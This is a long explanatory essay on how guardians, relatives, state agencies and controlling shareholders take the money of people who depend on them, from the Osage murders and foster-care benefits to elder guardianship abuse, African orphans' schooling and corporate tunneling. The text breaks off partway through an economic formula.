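In 1921 Congress required guardians for Osage people of half or more Indian ancestry unless federal officials had certified them as competent. County judges appointed local white businessmen and lawyers as guardians. A guardian could buy goods and resell them to his ward at several times the price, which is self-dealing that the loyalty rule forbids. The county court was supposed to stop him, but the judge was also a local man, and the county profited greatly from Osage money. One government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925.

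The rules also created an incentive for murder, because an Osage without a certificate could not sell a headright, but a white spouse could inherit it. William Hale, a rancher, arranged the murders of several relatives of his nephew's Osage wife so that their headrights would pass to her, and eventually to his family. At least two dozen people died in suspicious circumstances in the early 1920s, and not all of the deaths were connected to Hale.

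Local investigations failed. In 1923 the tribal council asked the federal government for help and later contributed to the cost. Federal agents arrested Hale in 1926, and a jury convicted him in 1929. In 1925 Congress had barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from Osage of half or more Indian ancestry. Few families recovered what their guardians had taken. In 2011 the federal government paid the tribe $380 million to settle a separate claim that it had mismanaged the tribe's oil income and trust funds.

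### Foster children's benefits

Some American children in foster care are entitled to Social Security payments because a parent has died or they are disabled. The Social Security Administration sends a child's money to a "representative payee", who must spend it in the child's interest. The agency is supposed to choose relatives or friends over the state, but it often appoints the state's child welfare department. Many of these departments use the money to repay themselves for the child's care.

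The child may never hear about it. If the state is also a young child's legal guardian, the official notice goes to the state.

Foster children in Washington State argued that this broke a federal law that protects benefits from creditors. They won in the state's highest court, but in 2003 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Washington State Department of Social and Health Services v. Guardianship Estate of Keffeler*. The law banned seizure by "legal process", such as a court order against a bank account. The justices held that a payee who spends money already in its hands isn't using legal process, and that food and shelter are proper uses of the benefits. They also worried that states would stop applying for benefits on children's behalf if they couldn't keep the money.

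The ruling is not absurd, because a parent who acts as payee also spends a child's benefits on food and rent. But the state must feed and house every foster child, and it does not bill those with no benefits. A child therefore gains little when the state applies for benefits only to keep them. A girl whose father paid into Social Security for 20 years may leave care with no more money than a girl whose father paid nothing.

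Change has come mainly from journalists, campaigners and state legislators. From 2018 Maryland made its agencies save at least 40% of foster children's benefits at ages 14 and 15, rising to 80% from age 18. In 2021 NPR and the Marshall Project reported that state agencies had taken more than $165 million of foster children's benefits in 2018. Arizona ended the practice by law in 2023, and several other states and cities restricted it. Late in 2025 federal officials urged governors to stop taking survivors' benefits from orphaned foster children. These reforms mostly help children now in care, and people who left care years ago have generally got nothing back.

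### Who can make a government pay?

All of these owners had rules to protect them. London's rules were stricter on paper than many modern ones, but nobody applied them to the City. The Osage had a county court, and foster children have a federal agency that is supposed to supervise payees. They still needed someone who could overrule the guardian and had a reason to do so.

Parliament helped the London orphans 11 years after the default, but the orphans had unusual advantages. There were many of them, many came from respectable families, and investors who had bought their claims wanted the same outcome. The Tories could also use their case against a Whig court of aldermen. Native American account holders had far less political influence. They depended on a banker who was willing to spend 15 years on a lawsuit, donors who helped pay for it, and federal judges the government could not fire.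 More than a century passed between the first allotments and the first payments.

Redress from a government also deters less than redress from a private trustee. A private trustee who has to give back £50,000 pays it out of their own money. London's coal buyers and American taxpayers paid for most of the settlements described here, and the officials who had lost the money generally kept their own money. Hale went to prison, but for crimes he committed as a private individual.

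Parliament gave up little of its own money to help the orphans, because it put much of the cost on London's trade. Foster children have a harder time getting help from state legislators, who have to replace the money in the state's budget if they vote to let the children keep it.

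## How do old people lose their savings to those who look after them?

An 82-year-old woman with $400,000 in the bank could lose it in three ways. A stranger can persuade her by phone to send it. Her son, or a carer who knows where she keeps her chequebook, can take it. Or a court can decide that she is unable to manage and appoint a guardian, who lawfully takes control of everything she owns and then misuses it. A guardian's theft is much harder to stop because she loses most of her legal rights when the guardian is appointed, whereas she still has all of them when the stranger phones.

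### Fraud by strangers

A common fraud starts with a fake virus warning on an old woman's computer, with a number to call. The man who answers pretends to work for a well-known computer company, charges her for a fake repair and persuades her to let him control the machine. Another fraudster may call her, claim to be from her bank and tell her to move her savings to a "secure" account, which is his. In an investment scam, criminals show her false profits on a fake trading site so that she sends more money, then demand taxes and fees when she tries to withdraw it. In most of these frauds she makes the payments herself, so they look normal to her bank.

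People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Nearly half of the money went into fake investments.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, counted only about $3 billion for the same age group and year. Its figure comes from consumer complaints, where giving an age is optional, and only 46% of fraud reports included one (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). If the people who left it blank were as old and had lost as much as the rest, the total would be about $6.5 billion, not far from the FBI's. People also seem to go to the FBI about larger losses. The average complaint from someone over 60 involved $38,500 at the FBI and about $6,400 at the FTC.

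Neither figure includes people who never complained. The FTC estimates that older adults actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*. The range is wide because nobody knows how often people fail to report very large losses, as the agency admits in a passage quoted in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026). Only 6% of older people's loss reports involved $100,000 or more, but those reports made up 70% of the money reported lost. Someone who empties a retirement account for a scammer may also owe income tax on the withdrawal.

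These figures don't show that old people are unusually gullible. Older adults reported losing money at lower rates than younger adults, and were much more likely to report a scam that had cost them nothing, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*. They may just be more willing to report a failed attempt. But they have more to lose and fewer working years in which to earn it back.

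A bank cashier has the best chance of noticing fraud. Victims at the counter often seem nervous, change their story about what the money is for, or stay on the phone with someone giving them instructions. Criminals therefore prefer apps and cash machines. Victims may be the last to realise they are being defrauded. Of the 10,143 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams whom the FBI contacted in the year to June 2026, 77% had not realised that the investment was a fraud.

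### Theft by relatives and carers

A son may already have his mother's bank card or password, so he doesn't need a false story to get her money. He may also have a power of attorney, a document in which she authorises him to act for her. Most American powers of attorney are "durable", meaning they remain valid after the signer can no longer make decisions, which is usually why people sign them.

The son then owes his mother a fiduciary duty, much like a trustee's. But no judge appointed him, he normally files no accounts, and no insurer has promised to repay what he steals. The lack of these safeguards makes a power of attorney cheap and private, but also easy to abuse. When the mother signs it, she can still check what her son does with it, but by the time he uses it she often can't.

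Some of the best evidence on who steals from old people comes from the suspicious transactions that banks report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. The bureau's *Elder Financial Exploitation* covers 155,415 reports about older customers, filed in the year to June 2023 and involving about $27 billion. Roughly 80% of the reports were about scams by strangers, and the rest were about theft by someone the victim knew. In nearly 40% of these thefts, the thief was the victim's adult child, who usually lived nearby. Professional carers were the next most common thieves. Most of the thieves paid themselves or their own bills and made little effort to hide it.

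The $27 billion includes attempted payments and some double counting, so it does not measure actual losses. Two banks filed a third of all the reports, so staff at other banks probably missed many cases. A bank is also more likely to notice a $50,000 transfer abroad than a son who withdraws $300 a week ($15,600 a year) of his mother's money from a cash machine near her house.

Surveys suggest that relatives are a bigger part of the problem. In 2014, Janey Peterson and colleagues published a telephone survey of more than 4,000 people aged 60 and over in New York State. It focused on exploitation by people in a position of trust, which about 2.7% said had happened to them in the past year. Family members were responsible in 58% of cases, friends and neighbours in 17%, and paid home carers in 15%. Researchers who compared the survey with agencies' records estimated that officials knew of only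 about one case in 44. The survey also probably missed many victims, since interviewers could not question people with advanced dementia.

FinCEN also quotes an estimate by AARP, the American lobby for older people, that exploitation costs victims $28.3 billion a year. AARP attributed nearly three quarters of that to people the victims knew. The banks' split was nearly the reverse, but they were counting reports, while AARP was estimating money lost.

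Most children never steal from a parent, out of affection and perhaps because their siblings would find out. But a mother whose son does steal has strong reasons to keep quiet. She may love him, and he may cook for her and drive her to the doctor. If the police arrest him, she could end up in a nursing home. So someone else usually has to notice the theft, such as a daughter who sees an odd bank statement or a care home's bookkeeper who asks why her bill is unpaid. State officials who investigate elder abuse can offer the mother help, but she can generally refuse it while she is still capable of deciding.

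### How a guardianship works

Suppose the woman has started to forget her bills and never signed a power of attorney. American states differ in the details, but almost any concerned adult can ask a court to appoint a guardian for her. The petitioner might be her daughter, a hospital that can't safely send her home, a care home seeking its fees, or a professional guardian seeking the appointment. The petitioner must supply medical evidence, which can be a specialist's full assessment or a short form signed by a doctor who has met the woman once.

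The court notifies the woman and her close relatives, and often sends someone to interview her. Many states also give her a lawyer. Some lawyers argue for what she wants and others for what they think is good for her, and she may not realise which kind she has. Most states require clear and convincing evidence that she can't manage, a stricter test than in an ordinary lawsuit. But if nobody objects, the hearing may last only a few minutes. In an emergency, the judge can appoint a temporary guardian first and hear from her later.

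A judge can limit a guardian's powers, for example to managing an old woman's investments. But full guardianship is more convenient, because nobody has to return to court each time her condition gets worse. Under full guardianship, she typically loses the right to sign contracts, sell her house, marry or vote, according to *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. The guardian shows the bank the court's order and takes over her accounts.

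When a court places an old woman under guardianship, her savings usually pay for the guardian, the guardian's lawyer and her own lawyer, and often for the lawyer of whoever asked the court to appoint the guardian. A guardian who charges $100 an hour for ten hours a month costs her $12,000 a year, and he largely decides how many hours the work takes. A judge is supposed to approve the fees, but has little way of knowing whether a phone call really took half an hour.

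An old woman's guardian lists her assets within a few months and then normally files accounts every year. In a busy county, a clerk may only check that the accounts have arrived and add up, so a guardian can hide theft by filing accounts that balance. Most guardianships of old people last until the person dies. If the woman recovers, she can ask the court to restore her rights, but she usually needs new medical evidence. The guardian can oppose her and may charge the legal fees to her estate, so that she pays for both sides.

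When a court appoints a guardian for an old woman, it protects her by taking away the legal force of her signature. A swindler can no longer get her to sign away the house, but she also can't hire a lawyer to challenge the guardian, and she has no money of her own to pay one. The guardian may decide where she lives and who visits her. If she reports that the guardian is stealing, even an honest official has some reason to doubt her, because a judge has already found that she doesn't understand her finances, and people with dementia often accuse others of theft when nothing is missing.

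### April Parks and the Norths

April Parks ran a guardianship business in Las Vegas, and over about 12 years courts made her the guardian of some 400 people. In 2013 she arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, who were 68 and 66, with a court order to remove them. Because Parks had filed an emergency petition, nobody had to tell the couple beforehand, and nobody told their daughter, Julie Belshe, who visited them often. The journalist Rachel Aviv reported in the *New Yorker* in 2017 that Parks had relied partly on a brief letter from a physician's assistant who had seen Rennie once.

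Parks moved the Norths to an assisted living home, took over their money and got rid of most of their belongings. Belshe complained for nearly two years. The couple got free in 2015, after the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* began investigating the county's guardianship system. By then they had lost most of their savings, and they moved in with their daughter.

Prosecutors accused Parks of charging several wards in full for the same work. If she spent an hour on an errand for five people and billed each of them for an hour, every bill would look reasonable by itself. An auditor would have to compare the wards' accounts and add up her hours to find the fraud.

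A grand jury indicted Parks and three associates in 2017 on more than 200 charges. She pleaded guilty to charges that included exploitation, theft and perjury, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. The court also ordered her to repay about $559,000, an average of less than $4,000 for each of the more than 150 victims prosecutors counted.

### What GAO found

The courts had plenty of warning, because GAO had published its investigation three years before Parks came for the Norths. GAO looked for cases from the previous 15 years in which a guardian had been convicted or held liable. It chose 20 from 15 states and Washington, DC, favouring those with professional guardians, many victims or large losses. In these 20 cases, guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people.

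In six of the cases, courts failed to screen the guardian properly. One guardian, a taxi driver in Missouri with a conviction for armed robbery, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the old man in the guardian's basement, dehydrated and wearing a diaper.

Courts failed to supervise the guardian in 12 cases. A guardian in Colorado filed no interim financial reports for three years, and court examiners told the victim's family that they didn't have the time or knowledge to deal with it. In Washington State, a professional guardian hid a man's will and filed motions that went against his written wishes and earned her $20,000 in legal fees. She received disciplinary letters but was still guardian of 86 adults when GAO reported.

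Officials who discovered a problem often failed to tell each other. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped paying a North Carolina man's benefits to his guardian, who had filed no accounts for two years. It resumed the payments when the accounts arrived and never told the court. The guardian took $332,730 over 14 years.

GAO also tested how states certify guardians by applying under two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. Its investigators obtained certification or met the requirements in all four states, including Nevada. GAO had picked states that didn't require fingerprints or long training courses, which made the test easier to pass. Still, no one in the four states checked the applicant's credit or whether the Social Security number was valid.

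Victims did not always get much back, even after a conviction. A court ordered an accountant in Colorado to repay more than $2.5 million, but by June 2010 he had paid $4,366. Two victims in Washington, DC, did better because their guardian was covered by bonds, and the insurers that issued them paid $70,000 of the $97,000 she owed.

### Are most guardians honest?

GAO chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common abuse is. It found hundreds of allegations from 1990 to 2010 but could not tell whether abuse was widespread. Gurnon's *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard* reports that GAO still couldn't tell in 2016, because there was too little data on how many guardians, wards and cases of abuse there were. Court officials told GAO that financial exploitation was among the most common kinds of abuse by guardians, according to McKnight's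 Senior Living, but we can't tell from this how many guardians steal.

The National Center for State Courts roughly estimates that 1.3 million American adults have guardians or conservators, who control at least $50 billion. A few hundred allegations in 20 years is tiny by comparison, but victims can't easily complain, so the low number isn't good evidence that most guardians are honest.

A better defence of guardians is that many of their wards have nobody else. Some have outlived their families, and others have relatives who live far away, refuse to help or have already robbed them. Without a guardian, the woman with $400,000 might lose her house over unpaid taxes, or keep sending money to a man she met online. Many guardians are relatives or volunteers who earn little or nothing, and a guardian has little to gain by robbing a ward with no savings. GAO accepted that many guardians serve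 their wards well. A reform that drove away honest guardians could leave their wards worse off.

### Reforms and bank holds

Nevada changed its law in 2017, after the Parks scandal. It now provides a lawyer for adults who face guardianship, and a state office employs investigators and auditors to help the courts. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2023 that also guarantees these adults a lawyer and requires guardians with several wards to become certified.

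The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a model law from 2017, goes further by barring courts from appointing a guardian if something less drastic would meet the person's needs. It also lets a ward send the court a grievance without filing a lawsuit. Relatives or friends must get notice of important changes, so that more people can spot trouble. Maine and Washington were the first to adopt the act, but states don't have to, and most have kept their own laws.

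Supported decision-making is one of the less drastic alternatives to guardianship. An old woman keeps her rights and chooses people to explain a contract or a bank statement to her, but decides for herself. In 2015 Texas became the first state to recognise such agreements by statute. She can still complain and hire a lawyer, which is an advantage over guardianship. But an untrustworthy helper can steer her, and the arrangement can't do much for someone with advanced dementia. Most of the research has been about younger people with intellectual disabilities, so there is little evidence on whether it prevents theft from old people.

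Better auditing might help in cases like Parks's. Minnesota, for example, has conservators file their accounts online and pays professional auditors to review them. But there is little proof of what works. GAO found that courts with little money may hesitate to pay for unproven monitoring methods, according to a summary by NAELA, an association of elder law attorneys. *Red Flags*, a resource page for state courts, acknowledges that its warning signs come from experts' experience, because no scientific study had established which ones reveal abuse. Funding can also fall through even when legislators agree on what to do. In 2006, California ordered its courts to investigate conservatorships more often, but the governor cut the funding the following year.

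Other reforms let financial firms stop the money before it leaves the account. Since 2018, US brokers have been allowed to delay a payment from an older customer's account for 15 business days, and sometimes longer, if they reasonably suspect exploitation. Many states have similar laws, some of which cover banks. The economists Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi compared states before and after they gave financial professionals such powers, and found a modest fall in suspected cases of exploitation. But holds can also delay legitimate payments. A customer who really wants to give her grandson $20,000 may have to wait weeks because her broker doubts her judgment.

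Banks filed about 2,000 reports a month of suspected theft from older customers in 2013 and nearly 7,500 in August 2019, according to FinCEN. They averaged almost 16,000 a month in the second half of 2023. Theft has probably increased, but bank staff have also had more training and encouragement to report it, and the counts don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

### Who gains by checking?

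American banks generally have to refund a payment that a thief made without the customer's permission, but not one that she was tricked into making herself. A bank that blocks a scam therefore saves its customer's money rather than its own, and may annoy her. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of such scams up to £85,000, with the sender's and receiver's banks each paying half, so both lose money when a fraud succeeds.

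Courts have less to gain from catching theft. A judge who hires an auditor has to pay for it from a tight budget, and the people he protects often can't vote or complain. If he hires nobody, he may never hear about the thefts he missed. Nevada's attorney general, who is elected, prosecuted Parks only after a daughter and a newspaper had made the guardianship system a public scandal.

Relatives often check the guardian's accounts instead of the court. Those who expect to inherit have a financial reason to do so, because anything the guardian steals reduces their share. But the cost of a better nurse reduces it too, so an heir may also object to honest spending. A ward without relatives depends on the court, which may not read the accounts.

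## Do families protect dependents better than rules do?

Most children who own something never have a trustee or a judge to look after it. A parent holds the savings, and if both parents die, a grandmother or an aunt usually takes over. Old people in countries with few pensions depend on relatives too. These relatives could often take the money without anyone finding out.

### Hamilton's rule for an aunt

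The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when rB > C. B is the benefit to the relative, C is the loss to the helper, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of genes they have in common through recent ancestors. Relatedness is one half between parent and child, one quarter between aunt and niece or grandparent and grandchild, one eighth between first cousins, and zero between strangers.

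Suppose an aunt looks after £1,000 that belongs to her orphaned niece. Their relatedness, r, is one quarter, so Hamilton's rule predicts that the aunt will leave the money alone only if it is worth more than four times as much to the girl as to her. That could easily be true if the aunt is rich and the girl needs school fees. If they are equally poor, the rule predicts that the aunt will take the money. The money would have to be worth more than twice as much to the child if a mother were looking after it, and more than eight times as much if a cousin were.

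Hamilton's rule shouldn't be applied too literally to money, because it measures costs and benefits in surviving offspring, which can't be converted into pounds. It describes which inherited tendencies spread over many generations, so it doesn't require relatives to calculate anything. If it did apply directly to money, mothers would take it from any child who needed it only slightly more than they did, and few mothers do. The rule can't explain why people protect wives or adopted children, who usually aren't their blood relatives. It also gives families little reason to protect the old. A woman of 75 will have no more children, so under the rule her welfare counts for little unless she helps to raise her grandchildren.

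The rule still roughly predicts that closer relatives will behave better on average, and that all relatives will behave worse when they have to give up more to be honest.

### The altruistic parent and the expected inheritance

Economists explain the same behaviour through the family budget. In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) considered a family whose head cares about the others' welfare and gives them money. His claim, known as the rotten kid theorem, was that even selfish members of such a family will act to maximise its total income (Bergstrom, 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*).

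Suppose a mother earns £100,000 and her selfish son earns £20,000, and she gives him enough to bring his spending up to 40% of the family's total income, or £48,000. Now he gets a chance to make £10,000 by a trick that costs her £30,000. The family's total income would fall to £100,000, and after she adjusted her gift he would have only £40,000 to spend, so he leaves her alone.

This works only while the mother can still decide how much to give her son after seeing what he has done. A woman with dementia whose son already has her bank card can't cut his allowance, so the protection described by the theorem weakens as she becomes more passive.

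It also assumes that family members care only about money. Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985), in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, considered a parent who also wants visits. Her son would otherwise visit less often than she would like, so she holds on to wealth that she could leave him and lets him know that his share depends on how he treats her. The threat works only if she would willingly leave money to at least one other person, such as a daughter. Otherwise the son knows that he will inherit however he treats her.

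Bernheim and colleagues tested this and found that American retirees with more wealth to leave got more visits and calls from their children, but only in families with more than one child. Maria Perozek repeated the test with newer data in 1998 and found that the link was not robust. Most American parents who write wills also divide their money equally, so the one child who did the caring gets no extra money for it, though they may reward her with the family heirlooms.

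A ten-year-old can't make a binding promise to support her parents in 40 years, even though they are paying for her education now. Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch (2011), in *Good Samaritans, Rotten Parent Theorem, Old Age, and Investment in Human Capital*, suggest that parents may instead try to shape her preferences, so that she will want to help them out of affection when they are old.

### Orphans and the head of the household

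Some of the best evidence on relatedness comes from African orphans. In *Orphans in Africa*, Case, Paxson and Ableidinger (2004) used 19 household surveys from ten countries, taken between 1992 and 2000, when AIDS was killing many parents. They studied school enrolment, which researchers can trace to a particular child, unlike a household's spending on food.

The study compared orphans aged 6 to 14 with other children in the same household, allowing for age and sex, so differences in wealth between households can't explain the results. Orphans were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be in school, and children who had lost both parents were 15.2 points less likely. About 66% of all children in that age group were enrolled. The gap was no smaller in richer households.

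How well children did depended largely on how they were related to the head of the household. The head's grandchildren generally did only a little worse than the head's own children, more distant relatives did worse, and children who lived with non-relatives did worst. In Kenya in 1998, orphans were 10 percentage points less likely to be in school than the children they lived with, but the gap shrank to half a point once Case and colleagues allowed for each child's relationship to the head. In Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, that relationship accounted for 30% to 60% of the gap. Adopted and foster children, whom the head counted as sons or daughters, also did fairly well.

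Grandparents may have taken in the most promising orphans and left the others to distant relatives. The surveys didn't measure ability, so Case and her co-authors couldn't rule this out, though they saw no reason to expect it. Evans and Miguel (2004), in *Orphans and Schooling in Africa*, followed more than 18,000 Kenyan children for five years, all of whom had both parents at the start. Those who lost a parent then attended school moderately less than those who didn't, and the effect was larger in poor households. That makes it harder to argue that orphans were simply different to begin with. But it doesn't settle how much relatedness matters. Ardington, who studied South African orphans, found that relatedness was only one of several ways a parent's death affected schooling.

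African parents often send a child to live with relatives, so orphans can be compared with children whose parents are alive but live elsewhere. When a grandparent or another relative was raising the child, enrolment was 11 percentage points lower if both parents had died than if both were alive. Among children who lived with non-relatives, the difference was 16.5 points. A grandmother is as closely related to an orphaned grandchild as to one whose parents are working in the city, so genes can't explain the gap among children living with relatives. Case and her co-authors suggest that absent parents may pay the school fees, choose better homes or check on the carers. A parent who checks on the carers, even by telephone, is acting as an enforcer.

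Some researchers recommend school subsidies or vouchers that only the orphan can use, because extra cash for the household might go to the other children. California similarly keeps part of a child actor's pay out of the parents' hands.

### Stepchildren

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found in Canadian records from 1974 to 1990 that stepfathers beat children under five to death at about 120 times the rate of genetic fathers. They argued that people evolved to feel less for children who are not their own.

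Critics have disputed both the number and the explanation. In 2000 Hans Temrin and colleagues found no extra risk to stepchildren in Swedish homicide records, but Daly and Wilson replied that the study had not properly allowed for the children's ages. The philosopher David Buller argued that officials are more likely to record a death as abuse when the suspect isn't the child's father. In 2019 Gavin Nobes and colleagues re-examined British homicides and estimated that the risk to young stepchildren was about 16 times that to genetic children, or about six times after allowing for the fathers' ages. That is still a large difference, but such killings are so rare that almost no stepfather commits one.

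Wills are a better guide to how stepparents handle money. A stepchild is 15% less likely to be in an American stepparent's will if the stepparent also has genetic children, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). But the difference disappears after nine years of living together, and a stepparent who regularly looks after the stepchild's own children also tends to include the stepchild. Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso describe a stepparent's relationship with a child as weak, like that of a genetic parent who has lost contact, so shared genes may not help a child whose parent is absent.

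Stepparents may also spend less on children from day to day. Case and her co-authors cite earlier research showing that households bought less healthy food when a child's birth mother was absent, and that mothers invested more in children's health than stepmothers did.

### Widows and their husbands' families

In much of eastern and southern Africa, a wife moves to her husband's village and farms land that his relatives regard as theirs. When he dies, they may take back the land, along with the cattle, the furniture and sometimes the house. His children may lose their home too, even when the relatives who take it are their own uncles.

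Antony Chapoto, Thomas Jayne and Nicole Mason followed Zambian households over several years in a study published in 2011. Within one to three years of a husband's death, widows who headed households controlled on average 35% less land than the household had held before. Widows from richer households lost a larger share of their land, and widows related to the local authorities were more secure.

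Zambia had passed a law against this in 1989. Under it, if a man dies without a will, half of his estate goes to his children and 20% to his widow, and relatives who drive them out commit a crime. But the law doesn't cover land that families hold under custom, which is most of the country's farmland. A widow who goes to the police may also have to keep living among the people she has accused.

### Killings of old women in Tanzania

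A dependent who owns almost nothing worth stealing can still be expensive to support. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel, 2005) collected reports of murders in 67 poor Tanzanian villages from 1992 to 2002. Village officials remembered 65 killings of supposed witches. Nearly all the victims were women, their average age was about 58, and the killers were typically relatives. Most victims came from households that owned fewer goods than their neighbours.

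A drought or flood cut a village's average income by about a quarter and roughly doubled the number of witch killings that year. Other murders did not increase, so a general breakdown of order probably doesn't explain the rise. Witch killings didn't increase during epidemics, although villagers commonly blame witches for illness. Miguel concluded that the loss of income was a key cause.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Allowing for years that were bad across the whole district reduced the estimated effect by about a third, and it was no longer statistically significant. Poverty also can't be the only cause, because two thirds of Tanzania's reported witch killings happen in the regions where the Sukuma people live, which have about 12% of the country's population. Many places that are just as poor and dry have far fewer killings.

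Cox and Fafchamps point out that extended families matter most in poor countries because people there have little insurance or welfare. But relatives who farm the same valley all lose their crops in the same drought, so an old woman's family is least able to support her when she has no other help.

The law forbade these killings. In the 1970s and 1980s the Tanzanian authorities arrested 1,622 people in connection with witch killings and convicted seven. The courts lacked witnesses because the people who knew what had happened were often relatives who had taken part.

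Miguel suggests giving old women a regular pension, so that a household that lost its grandmother would also lose income. Witch killings fell sharply in South Africa's Northern Province after the country introduced an old-age pension there in the early 1990s, though many other things changed in those years. A pension has an advantage over land because it stops when the owner dies, so her family gains by keeping her alive. The white spouses of Osage headright owners could profit from a death because they inherited the income. The parent in the bequest theory faces a similar problem, since the wealth that encourages her children to visit also rewards them when she dies.

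### Contracts for room and board

Medieval English peasants often put in writing the duties that relatives owed each other out of affection. An old couple who could no longer plough handed their holding to a son in return for food and a place to live, and the lord's manor court recorded the terms.

In 1294, at Cranfield in Bedfordshire, Elyas de Bretendon gave up his land to his son John. John had to house Elyas and his wife Christine and give them suitable food and drink for the rest of their lives. The family evidently thought a quarrel was likely enough to plan for. If they quarrelled and couldn't live together, John had to provide a separate house and a yearly supply of grain, including three quarters (about 650 kilograms) of wheat and smaller amounts of barley, beans and peas.

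John was an adult, so he could make the promise that a ten-year-old can't. If he stopped delivering the grain, his parents could complain to the court, where their neighbours served as jurors, and he risked a fine or the loss of the land. Old people without children could make the same kind of contract with someone unrelated. Farmers in Germany, Austria and Scandinavia used similar agreements for centuries, sometimes specifying which room the old couple would have and how much firewood. It is hard to tell how often people kept these promises, because the court usually recorded nothing more about a contract that caused no trouble.

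### Taking back a gift in India

In 2007 India's parliament passed a law for old people whose children neglected them after they gave away their property. Its statement of purpose mentions the decline of the joint family and the many widows who had to live alone. If someone over 60 gives away property on condition that the recipient will provide for their basic needs, and the recipient doesn't, a tribunal can cancel the gift as if the recipient had obtained it by fraud or pressure.

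The dispute in the Supreme Court of India's *Urmila Dixit Versus Sunil Sharan Dixit and Ors* (2025) was over a property that Urmila Dixit bought in 1968 and gave to her son in September 2019. The deed stated that he maintained her and provided for everything. Under a separate document, which the son later called a forgery, he would care for his parents until they died, and his mother could take the property back if he did not. In December 2020 she asked the tribunal to cancel the gift, alleging that he had attacked her and her husband to make them hand over more property.

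A tribunal cancelled the deed that gave a mother's property to her son, but in 2022 two judges of the Madhya Pradesh High Court reversed the decision because they found no condition in the deed that he must maintain her. On 2 January 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the mother and ordered her son to return the property by the end of February. The judges thought the High Court had been too strict in reading a law meant to help old people.

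In another case in 2022, the Supreme Court had refused to cancel a gift because nobody had claimed that it came with a condition. It remarked that parents very often make such gifts out of love and expect nothing in return. The 2025 judges still required a condition but were more willing to find one. Conventus Law complains that their ruling raised more questions than it answered. Later in 2025, according to Verdictum, the Delhi High Court reasoned that love, affection and care in old age lead parents to make these gifts. The Delhi judges thus treated a mother's love as a sign that she expected care, the opposite of what the Supreme Court had inferred from it in 2022.

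A generous reading of the law may discourage banks from lending against a house that the owner's mother could reclaim. The Cranfield contract avoided this uncertainty by setting out the terms in advance. The Indian law was supposed to be quick, but Dixit had to accuse her own son and wait four years.

### Where affection and rules both fail

The evidence partly supports the view that affection protects people when the relatives are close and the sums are modest, and that rules work when someone enforces them. African orphans did better with closer relatives, though years spent together seem to matter as well as genes. A living parent also made a difference, even when the carer was a grandmother. But the old women in Tanzania were not safe despite having close family around them. Adult children were also the most common thieves in American banks' reports of theft by people the victim knew.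 This doesn't show that children are less honest than more distant relatives, who seldom have access to the victim's bank account.

The evidence that modest sums are safer is weaker. Zambian widows with more land lost a larger share of it, but the Tanzanian victims were mostly poor, and the schooling gap was about the same in rich and poor households. The cost of honesty to a relative, compared with what he can afford, may predict his behavior better than the size of the fortune does.

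Families look after far more people than courts could, and at much lower cost. Rules are most useful when affection fails, as it did for Dixit. Relatives can also help enforce rules, by suing on a child's behalf or by having influence in the village. But families and rules stop supporting each other when relatives unite against the dependent, because those who might have testified or complained for her no longer will.

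Someone outside the family then has to want to act. The lord of an English manor did, because he collected a fee when the land changed hands and got a tenant strong enough to work it. An Indian magistrate earns the same salary whether or not he returns a mother's house to her, but his government spends less on the old if their children support them. Tanzanian officials had more to lose than gain by pursuing the killers, since their neighbours might think they were siding with witches, or accuse them of being witches themselves.

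## What stops a controlling owner from draining a company?

A small shareholder can't rely on affection, because the controlling owner has probably never heard of her. She can't demand her money back, because the company doesn't have to buy back her shares, and the directors decide whether to pay a dividend. She can sell, but the buyer will face the same directors and so will pay less.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002) write in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* that in most countries a founding family or another dominant owner controls the typical large listed company. They think the main danger to small shareholders in such companies is an owner who takes their money, often legally, rather than a hired manager who neglects them.

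### Control with a quarter of the profits

A family can control a company while owning little of it. Suppose it owns 51% of firm A, and firm A owns 51% of firm B. The family's votes decide who runs A, and A's votes decide who runs B. But if B pays out £100 in dividends, only £51 goes to A, and the family's share of that is £26. If B owned 51% of a third firm, the family would control that firm too, with a claim to only 13% of its profits. Economists call this structure a pyramid. Shares with extra votes can also let a family control a company with a small stake.

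Now suppose B sells the family a warehouse worth £100 million for £60 million. B loses £40 million. The family bears £10.4 million of the loss through its 26% stake and gains £40 million on the warehouse, so its net gain is £29.6 million. B's other shareholders lose £19.6 million, and A's lose £10 million. If the family owned all of B, it would gain nothing from the sale.

Tunneling is the transfer of a company's assets or profits to its controlling owner at the expense of the other shareholders. The word comes from formerly communist countries, where company assets vanished as if through underground tunnels, according to NBER's *Tunneling Directs Profits to Controlling Shareholders*.

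### How much is worth taking?

La Porta and his co-authors modelled a controlling owner who cares only about money. He owns a fraction α of the company and diverts a fraction s of its profits. Diverting money is costly, because he has to set up intermediary companies and take legal risks. They write this cost as c(k, s), where k measures how well the law protects shareholders. For each pound of profit, he ends up with

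α(1 − s) + s − c(k, s)

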